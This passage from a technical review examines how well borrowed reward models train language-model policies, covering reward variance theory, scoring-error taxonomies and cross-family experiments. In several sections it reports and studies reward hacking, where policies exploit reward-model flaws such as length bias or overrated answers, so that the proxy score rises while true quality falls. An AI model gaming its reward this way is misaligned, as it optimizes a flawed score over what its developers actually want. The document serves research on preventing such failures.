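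Wang and colleagues conclude that larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers from the policy. Their experiment varied the size of the reward model and kept the data and policy fixed, which supports the slightly weaker claim that a better reward model resists length hacking on this policy. The 72-billion-parameter model was also better on familiar material, scoring 95.2% on the original RewardBench against 92.0% for the smallest. Without a second set of reward models trained on the policy's own answers, one can't tell whether size helps especially under mismatch or helps everywhere. In either case, the practical advice for a borrower may be to use the larger model if they can afford it.

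Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, which the team blamed on inaccurate rewards. They therefore took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data and left out mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checking is more reliable. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

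Unfamiliar input also helped. If the policy ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, the program sent the whole unfinished text to the reward model, which had not been trained on such text and usually gave it a low score. This discouraged rambling, but only by luck, since a different reward model might have scored the same text highly. Prompts are easier to control, although someone who downloads a reward model can match its training prompts only if the developer has published them.

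## Can an accurate reward model still fail to teach a policy?

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still improve a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy tends to write. Training then hardly changes the policy, whereas overoptimization moves it in a wrong direction. Razin and colleagues worked out the theory and tested it on small language models. Their results matter for reusing a reward model because the speed of learning depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

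### Reward variance

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 0.9 and every other answer 0.1. One policy writes A half the time. Its answers average 0.5, and each score is 0.4 from that average, so the variance of the scores is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. A second policy writes A once in 1,000 attempts. Almost all its answers score 0.1, and the variance is $0.001 \times 0.999 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.00064$, about 1/250 of the first policy's, even though the reward model ranks the answers identically in both cases.

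Reward variance is this spread of scores over the answers that a policy $\pi$ writes to a prompt $x$:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between the scores of two of the policy's answers. Ranking accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, not on the size of the gap.

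To see why a small spread slows training, take the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer. Raising that number makes the answer more likely. The gradient of the average score, which sets the size and direction of each training step, is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-V(x)\big),$$

where $V(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Training therefore promotes an answer strongly only if the policy already writes it fairly often and its score is well above average. For answer A, the gradient is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ with the first policy and about 0.0008 with the second. If the remaining probability is thinly spread over many answers, raising A's share by 25 percentage points takes about 200 times as long from 1 in 1,000 as from one half.

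That calculation assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples. A batch of 16 answers from the second policy includes A on only 1.6% of prompts. On the other prompts, the scores are equal, so the policy learns nothing.

### Three theorems

Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. The reward can be either the proxy or the gold reward. Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues gives a minimum:

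$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of training prompts, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. A 250-fold drop in variance raises this minimum about 6.3 times. The actual slowdown can be much larger, as in the example above.

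The exponent comes from splitting the answers into two groups. Answers that score within some distance $c$ of the average can add only an amount proportional to $c$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $\operatorname{Var}/c^2$ of the policy's answers score further from the average. The gradient is therefore no larger than a term proportional to $c$ plus a term proportional to $\operatorname{Var}/c^2$, and setting $c$ proportional to $\operatorname{Var}^{1/3}$ balances the two. The rest of the proof shows that while the variance is small, it can grow only slowly, so the gradient stays small too.

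Theorem 2 shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to a single excellent answer and scores near zero to the rest, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training with it still leads the policy to the excellent answer, in a time at most inversely proportional to that answer's initial probability under the policy.

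The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training policies. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

Theorem 3 bears most directly on borrowing a reward model. Suppose P and Q are both excellent answers. One reward model scores P at +1 and everything else at −1, and another does the same for Q. One policy often writes P and almost never Q, while a second policy does the reverse. Each reward model quickly trains the policy that often writes its preferred answer, and trains the other arbitrarily slowly. Both policies start with the same average gold reward, so the difference in speed comes entirely from how well the reward model fits the policy.

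These reward models are extreme constructions, and the theorems don't show that public ones behave like them. Theorem 1 applies to ordinary language models that generate one token at a time. Theorems 2 and 3 assume the simple policy with a separate number for each answer, so learning about one answer has no effect on similar ones. All three assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps. A change in the constant $C$ could also offset low variance if the network became much more sensitive to its parameters during training.

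### One policy, six reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model that they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained five reward models from the policy's starting checkpoint, using pairs of answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a public reward model, labelled every pair and supplied the gold reward. The five reward models differed only in the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself. For the remaining prompts, the researchers used UltraFeedback's answers, which came from other models.

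A sixth reward model uses ArmoRM's own scores but divides them by 1,000 on half the prompts. This keeps the ranking perfect but removes nearly all the spread in scores on those prompts.

To compare the reward models fairly, the researchers divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers (10 to each of 500 prompts). This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share of the variation that is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and can't be used to teach the policy which answers to prefer.

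| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
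| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model trained only on other models' answers had half the variance of the one trained only on the policy's own. Of the five reward models, it was the least accurate on the policy's answers but the most accurate on UltraFeedback's. A developer who chose by UltraFeedback accuracy would therefore have picked the model with the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy for this policy. Because the base model, labeller and number of prompts were the same, this is strong evidence that answer mismatch alone can reduce both variance and accuracy.

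The researchers then trained the policy three times with each reward model, using RLOO. The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. This is a demonstration rather than a realistic case, since the policy could learn almost nothing from half the prompts. More surprisingly, early in training, training on a proxy reward model could raise the unmodified ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

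The advantage may not last, because with longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

Razin and colleagues measured how well each property of a reward model predicted the gain in gold reward after half a pass through the training prompts. They repeated the experiment in three variations with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

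| Setting | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' training data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

(The accuracy in the last column covers both the policy's and UltraFeedback's answers.)

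Each correlation is based on only six reward models. One of them was built to be an extreme case, which helps explain the negative correlation for accuracy. Variance alone was a strong predictor only in the first setting. Combining it with accuracy gave better predictions in all four settings, but they were still poor in the last.

In that last setting, the policy learned to imitate the preferred answers in the reward models' training data before reinforcement learning, so its answers became more like UltraFeedback's. This brought the score variance of the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs close to that of the one trained on the policy's own answers (0.746 against 0.755). But the UltraFeedback model was still much less accurate on the policy's answers, at 56.7% against 70.2%.

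*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the more accurate judge need not give the better policy. It compared judges trained for the task with off-the-shelf ones, using policies with 4 billion parameters. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy trained with the specialized judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. When the judges answered directly, the specialized one kept its advantage throughout. The ranking of two reward models can therefore depend on when training stops.

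### Four public reward models

Theorem 3 predicts that the best reward model varies with the policy. To test this, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train six policies, with ArmoRM again as the gold standard. On RewardBench, a public accuracy benchmark, RM-Gemma-2B scored 65.4, RM-Tulu-V2-8B scored 74.5, the Gemma-based GRM model scored 88.4, and the Llama-based GRM model scored 90.9. In the table of gold-reward gains below, "SFT" marks policies that the researchers fine-tuned on UltraFeedback answers, and "Instruct" marks Meta's post-trained versions.

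| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

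Each of the three smallest policies had a different best reward model, although the lead on Pythia-1B was well within the variation between runs. The contrast was clearest between the two small Llama policies, where RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best for the SFT version and the worst for the Instruct version. Both versions descend from the same base model, so differences in post-training were enough to change the reward models' ranking.

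The results for the three larger policies support the theorem less. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which also had the highest RewardBench score, was the best reward model for all three, though only barely for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A developer who used it for every policy would have lost at most 16% of the best available gain. But that limit depends on the training algorithm. With GRPO instead of RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B SFT, where all four reward models did about equally well, and on Pythia-1B, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B achieved only about half the gain of GRM-Gemma-2-2B.

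High variance isn't enough on its own. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the four reward models on every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was never the best by gold reward. On Llama-3.2-1B SFT, its own score rose by 0.90 and the gold reward by 0.27, compared with 0.74 and 0.32 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B. RM-Gemma-2B correctly ranked only 64–68% of pairs of the policies' own answers, while the others ranked 70–76% correctly. Its widely spread scores changed the policy quickly, but much of that change brought no real improvement, which is how reward hacking starts. The runs lasted only one pass through the prompts, probably too short to show whether the gold reward would eventually fall.

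All these gains are in ArmoRM's scores, not human judgements, so a reward model that shares ArmoRM's mistakes would look better in this test than it is. The policies were also small by current standards, at 3 billion parameters or fewer. Wang and colleagues measured policies on ArenaHard instead in the Nemotron-Cascade experiments. They likewise found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy, and that susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more.

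### Why rescaling is not enough

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. This fixes low variance if the reward model merely uses small units. If the gaps between scores are small because the reward model barely distinguishes between the policy's answers, multiplying them also magnifies the noise. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

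Standard GRPO already rescales the scores for each prompt by dividing them by their standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, derives a minimum error for the resulting gradient estimate. Other things equal, this minimum is inversely proportional to both the reward variance and the number of answers sampled. If the variance falls by a factor of 250, the developer needs 250 times as many answers per prompt to keep the same minimum.

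*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 across the answers to one prompt and 0.1 across the answers to another, noise makes up 20% of the score variance for the first prompt and 80% for the second. Normalization divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which gives both prompts the same weight in training. In an experiment with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, leaving out this division improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's answers. Leaving it out made little difference when the rewards were free of noise.

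Image generation has the same problem. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), two widely used image reward models give almost identical scores to different pictures made from the same prompt. Normalization turns these trivial differences into strong training signals, so the proxy reward keeps rising while the pictures get worse. Low reward variance can cause reward hacking as well as slow learning, depending on how the algorithm handles it.

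Another option is to choose prompts whose responses already get different scores. *MMR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, proves a companion to Theorem 1. For a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is measured by the reward model's own score, so this option too helps only if the score is accurate.

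### Which mistakes matter for a given policy?

Variance measures how widely the scores spread, but not which answers the reward model gets wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies scoring mistakes by their effect on training. Its analysis assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy. As in the gradient formula above, an answer tends to become more likely if its score is above the policy's average, and its probability rises faster if the policy already generates it often.

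| Scoring mistake | When it applies | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | The policy can learn to write the bad answer | Harmful: reward hacking |
| A bad answer gets a middling, above-average score | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Harmful: training stalls |
| An answer other than the best gets a wrong score | The score is below the policy's average | Usually benign |
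| An answer gets a wrong score | The policy almost never writes it | Benign for a time |
| A mediocre answer scores too low | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Can be beneficial |

An error in the reward model can sometimes help a policy learn. In simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a gold reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose a policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, so its average reward is −0.44. With accurate scores, the gradient for the mediocre answer is $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.372$, against $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.0144$ for the best one. The policy soon writes mostly the mediocre answer and can continue to do so for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer is above average, and the policy moves straight towards it.

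The example also shows that initial variance can be a misleading guide. It is about 0.70 with the accurate scores and 0.04 with the wrong ones, yet the policy reaches the best answer sooner with the wrong scores. With the accurate scores, the variance starts high but falls as the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

The benefit depends on how the policy generalizes. If the mediocre answer closely resembles the best one, learning to write it may also make the best answer more likely. Giving the mediocre answer a low score could then slow training, and when the two are extremely similar, the policy may never reach the best answer unless the mediocre one gets a middling score.

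Shang and colleagues found some practical support for this in tests that used automatic checks instead of a learned reward model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

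A reward error on an output the policy almost never writes can be harmless in a short run but serious in a long one, as with the overrated apologies that strong optimization made common. For the guarantee to hold, the output's starting probability must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest version of the model, each extra unit of time cuts that limit by a factor of about 22,000.

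The same mistake in a borrowed reward model can affect different policies in different ways. Suppose the model wrongly gives 3 points to a confident but false answer. Training will generally make that answer less likely if a strong policy's answers average 5 points, but will reinforce it if a weaker policy's answers average 1 point, because the false answer then scores above average. Shang and colleagues built some of these distinctions into new accuracy measures, but the correlations with training results stayed below 0.4.

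## Does the reward model need to share the policy's base model?

How useful a reward model is depends on the policy, and measuring the fit for every pairing takes work. Malik and colleagues offer a rule based on ancestry that is much easier to apply. They recommend that the reward model for RLHF come from the same lineage as the policy, because otherwise the trained policy can turn out much worse. Their evidence is a PPO experiment with 17 reward models, in which the three from a different lineage barely improved the policy.

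The shortfall was large, but all 17 reward models descended from the same pretrained Llama model, so the mismatch came from post-training. Other teams have successfully trained policies with reward models from different model families. The rule therefore probably reflects a real effect in one setup, but there is little evidence that it holds in general.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

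Malik and colleagues started with Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy, which had not yet had any preference training. For each reward model, they trained this policy using PPO on prompts from the Tulu 3 preference mix, with a KL weight $\lambda$ of 0.05. They averaged the results over nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite and reported the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings.

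Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. A useful target is Tulu 3 8B DPO, which averaged 60.3. It was trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Each reward model started from one of three checkpoints: the policy itself, Tulu 3 8B RL (a later model in the same series), or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The preference pairs came from the Tulu mix, from a mix of 80,000 pairs that Skywork selected from existing datasets, or from both.

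| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | Number of reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 1 | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 1 | 69.4 | 56.4 |
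| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |

The first three rows cover nine reward models that started from a Tulu checkpoint and were trained at least partly on the Tulu mix. All nine brought the policy to about the level of DPO, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, yet they raised the policy's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

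That is poor compared with the last row. Malik and colleagues flipped preference labels to create some bad reward models as controls. The best of these scored only 42.0 on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it reached 56.4, as high as the best policy trained with a Llama-based reward model. Because the reported figure comes from the best checkpoint, a policy with a reported score of 54.5 had hardly improved at any checkpoint they evaluated.

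Two reward models were built on Tulu 3 8B RL, which had been trained further after the SFT stage and so was not identical to the policy. They worked as well as the others, so a reward model can apparently start from a further-trained version of the policy's checkpoint without performing worse.

Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based reward models "off policy", meaning that they descend from a different post-trained checkpoint than the policy does. The term usually refers to which model wrote the answers. In that sense, these reward models had some on-policy training data, because the Tulu mix included answers from the policy itself, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Even so, using them to train the policy gave poor results.

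### Starting checkpoint or training data?

The reward models differ in several ways, but seven of them were trained with the same learning rate, one pass through the data and correct labels. Comparing these seven makes it possible to look at the starting checkpoint and the data separately. The table gives the policy's score after PPO for each.

| Preference data | Reward model started from Tulu 3 8B SFT | Reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
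|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 59.5 and 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Skywork | 58.5 | not tested |

Reward models trained from Tulu gave a gain of about 6 points. Starting from Llama Instruct instead reduced that gain by about 3.5 points (about 60%) with the Tulu data and 5.3 points (over 80%) with both datasets.

Two cells each contain two reward models with the same listed recipe. The results within these pairs differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The effect of the starting checkpoint is roughly three to four times the larger difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

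The effect of the data is less clear. Among the reward models that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the one trained only on Skywork pairs did 1.4 points worse than the average of the two trained on the Tulu mix, a gap close to the noise. A second Skywork-only reward model, trained for two passes, did even worse, at 57.0. Both did worse than all nine reward models trained on the Tulu mix, so the data probably mattered too, though less than the checkpoint.

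Malik and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to prompts, since PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix, which differ from those in the Skywork mix. But the mixes also differ in size, label sources and the models that wrote the answers. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs did no harm, which suggests that the drop came from missing Tulu data rather than harmful Skywork data.

The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT model, so they could evidently rank the policy's initial answers. But their scores may have been too close together for the policy to learn much from them, or they may have misjudged the answers it wrote later in training. Reward models tend to slightly favour their own base model's writing, which might have pulled the policy in an unhelpful direction. Something in the PPO setup could also have put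 them at a disadvantage. The published scores aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

### Other explanations for the gap

The experiment has 17 reward models but compares only two lineages, on one policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may be a poor starting point for reward models used in PPO, whatever the policy. Ruling this out would require training a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy with the same reward models. If sharing a lineage matters, the Llama-based reward models should do better than the others on that policy. If they still did worse, the problem would be the checkpoint rather than the mismatch.

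Experiments by Razin and colleagues nearly test whether a shared base model matters. RM-Tulu-V2-8B worked much better for one small Llama policy than for another with different post-training, but it wasn't derived from either, so a shared origin can't explain the difference.

PPO also trains a second network, the value network, which reads a partial answer and predicts the score the finished answer will get. In the simplest version, PPO makes an answer more likely if its score is higher than the prediction. If a good answer scores 2, PPO makes it more likely when the value network predicted 1.5, but less likely when a badly calibrated value network predicted 2.5. The value network improves during training, but a poor start can waste many early updates.

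Developers often start the value network from the reward model's weights. Malik and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they used for theirs. If they followed the common practice, every change of reward model also changed the value network, so the Llama-based runs differed from the others in both components. The poor results might then reflect a value network that adapted badly to Tulu's partial answers, even if the reward model's scores were good. Repeating the comparison with GRPO or RLOO, which have no value network, would help test this explanation.

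Chat templates could also matter. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a tokenizer but mark the speakers' turns differently. The shared tokenizer allows a training program to pass a Tulu policy's tokens straight to a Llama-based reward model, which would then receive text in Tulu's template. This could distort the scores unless the reward model had been trained on text in that template.

The scale of the scores, which affects how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy, is a less likely cause. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with $\lambda = 0.0325$, which has the same effect as making the scores about 1.5 times larger relative to the penalty, and the gap remained. This rules out a modest difference in scale as the cause, but not a tenfold one.

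If "same lineage" means a shared pretrained base, the experiment also doesn't test whether it is necessary, because every reward model descended from Llama 3.1 8B Base, as did the policy. Sharing that base was not enough for good results in this setup, since the three reward models built on Llama Instruct did badly.

### Five public reward models and four policies

A better way to look for a family effect is to pair several reward models with several policies. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with PPO in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, using five public reward models as baselines for their new type of reward model. They averaged each policy's scores over 20 benchmarks covering general tasks, instruction following, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The table shows how much that average changed after training, with same-family pairs in bold.

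| Reward model (base family) | InternLM3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B (InternLM2) | **+1.33** | +0.70 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B (InternLM2) | **+1.60** | +0.34 | +1.20 | +0.76 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (Llama 3.1) | +1.43 | **+1.86** | +2.09 | +1.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B (Gemma 2) | +1.85 | +2.08 | +2.89 | +2.15 |
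| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback (Qwen2.5) | +4.00 | +2.28 | **+3.88** | **+2.66** |
| Policy's score before training | 56.49 | 47.36 | 54.95 | 64.49 |

Of the 15 pairs from different families, 13 improved the policy. The largest gain in the table also came from a mixed pair, the Qwen-based WorldPM and the InternLM3 policy. WorldPM was the best of the five reward models for every policy, and the Gemma-based Skywork model was always second, so a developer could have picked the best reward model here without knowing anything about the policy.

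The Llama policy is the most direct test of the same-lineage rule. Dou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same checkpoint Skywork-Reward-8B started from, so the two match as closely as any pair in the Tulu experiment. Skywork-Reward-8B still did slightly worse than the Gemma-based and Qwen-based reward models, which had no such connection to the policy. Those models were much larger, though, at 27 and 72 billion parameters, and their size may have made up for the mismatch.

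To allow for differences in reward-model quality, one can check whether related pairs did better than their individual averages would predict. The four policies gained 1.74 points on average with Skywork-Reward-8B. The Llama policy gained 1.45 points on average across the five reward models, and the average over all 20 pairs was 1.72. If Skywork-Reward-8B and the Llama policy had no special fit, their expected gain would be $1.74 + 1.45 - 1.72 = 1.47$ points. The actual gain was 1.86, about 0.4 points more than expected.

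Fitting a single bonus to all five same-family pairs in this way gives about 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.3. This is weak evidence of a small family effect, and the estimate is far below the 3.5 to 5.3 points in the Tulu experiment. The choice of reward model mattered much more, with average gains ranging from 0.46 points for InternLM2-Reward-7B to 3.21 for WorldPM.

However, the averages obscure losses in coding. Scores on general tasks rose in all 20 runs, but coding scores fell in 15 of them. The largest drops occurred when the two InternLM2 reward models were used with the Llama policy, whose coding score fell from 70.7 to about 59. With the related InternLM3 policy, the same reward models changed the coding score by +4.2 and −0.2 points. This is the clearest sign of a family effect in the data, although there are other possible explanations, such as InternLM3 being less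 easily degraded by training. Coding scores can also fall when the reward model and policy share a family, as the Llama policy's did by about 3 points with Skywork-Reward-8B.

These results also do not directly contradict those of Malik and colleagues. The public reward models raised the policies' average scores by a mean of 1.7 points, no more than the better Llama-based reward models achieved on Tulu. But Dou and colleagues started from policies that had already undergone full post-training and so had less room to improve. Even the closely matched Llama pair gained less than 2 points, whereas Tulu 3 8B SFT could gain 6.

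The new reward models in the same paper, which Dou and colleagues call POLAR, show that a large gain is possible across model families. They start from InternLM2.5 models and are trained first to tell whether two answers came from the same policy, then on human rankings. During PPO, POLAR compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter version raised the Llama policy's average by 9.0 points, compared with 6.7 points for the InternLM3 policy, which is more closely related to POLAR.

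POLAR's gains aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because POLAR is given the reference and so has an easier task than an ordinary reward model. But the references alone don't explain the gains. Fine-tuning the InternLM3 policy to imitate the same references left its average unchanged at 56.4, while training with POLAR raised it to 63.2. So what POLAR had learned about answers also helped a policy from another family.

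### Rufus-Air: a Qwen-based reward model for a GLM policy

In the most realistic case, Chang and colleagues at Amazon used a public reward model in a complete post-training pipeline. Their policy, Rufus-Air, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, comes from a different model family and is much smaller.

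The policy went through supervised fine-tuning and six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use before the borrowed reward model was used. Many of the rewards in those stages came from automatic checks. Chang and colleagues left RLHF until last because a learned reward is easier to game, and putting it last limits how long the policy trains against it. They used GRPO, which has no value network that could complicate the result.

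On the AI-judged Arena-Hard v2 test, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The stage did little harm elsewhere. In the team's own monitoring, the IFBench score for instruction following rose from 80.0 to 80.7, and the AIME 2024 mathematics score fell from 85.0 to 83.75.

This is good evidence that a reward model from another family can be useful, but without a matched reward model for comparison, we can't tell whether one would have done better. GLM-4.5-Air, which GLM's developers post-trained from the same base, scored 60.3% on creative writing, still ahead of Rufus-Air, but was far behind on hard prompts, at 55.0%. An AI judge and a reward model may also both give high scores to qualities that human readers don't value, which would inflate the apparent gain.

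The result also depended on choosing prompts carefully. Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets. They needed only the prompts, since the policy wrote its own answers and the reward model scored them. Training on the raw prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of helpfulness and safety conversations, noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex constraints or tool use were also unsuitable because the reward model couldn't reliably score the answers.

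They settled on the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts left after removing examples with empty or otherwise defective responses. The policy and reward model came from different families in every one of these attempts, so that mismatch can't explain why some failed and one succeeded. The prompts made the difference, as they may have for the Skywork-only reward models in the Tulu experiment.

The team also added a length penalty, because the policy's answers had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. The penalty lowers the score of an over-long answer only if that score is positive. This works for one reward model but may not work for another, because a Bradley-Terry model's zero point is arbitrary. A replacement that ranked every answer identically but gave scores 10 points lower could switch the penalty off for most answers.

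Training was also short. The released model is the checkpoint from iteration 29, and a longer run would have given the policy more opportunity to find the reward model's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues therefore showed that a borrowed reward model can work for a limited job, provided that it can evaluate responses to the prompts used and that there is some protection against its most predictable flaw.

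### How strong is the same-lineage rule?

No published study appears to have repeated the Tulu experiment with a different policy or another alternative checkpoint. The closest work from 2026 is by Shang and colleagues, who trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, using RLOO and three runs per pair. They chose reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and asked how well accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward, but not whether policies did better with related reward models. The calculation applied above to the POLAR data could also be applied to their results, and should give a much more precise answer because they cover 52 pairs with repeated runs.

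In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with PPO against ten public reward models from different groups. They wanted to predict the result of reinforcement learning on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. They describe each trained policy by how much more or less likely each answer is than under the starting policy.

In a separate set of 20 policies, each trained on a simple programmed reward such as formality or readability, these changes varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the starting model may have only a few directions that are easy to amplify. If the same is true of learned reward models, two from different families might often push a policy in similar directions even when their scores differ considerably. That would help explain why mixed pairs so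 often work, but nobody has tested this explanation with lineage as a variable.

In the medical experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the checkpoint that did so badly with Tulu. Yet the one trained on a Qwen3 policy's own answers more than doubled that policy's win rate. A reward model built on Llama Instruct can evidently be used to train a policy from another family, at least with GRPO and suitable data.

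The same-lineage rule is a sensible default for a team training its own reward model for PPO. The team already has the policy's checkpoint, so starting from it requires nothing extra. In the only controlled comparison, this choice did better by a wide margin, though the reason is uncertain. The rule matters less for best-of-N sampling, where the Llama-based reward models did best.

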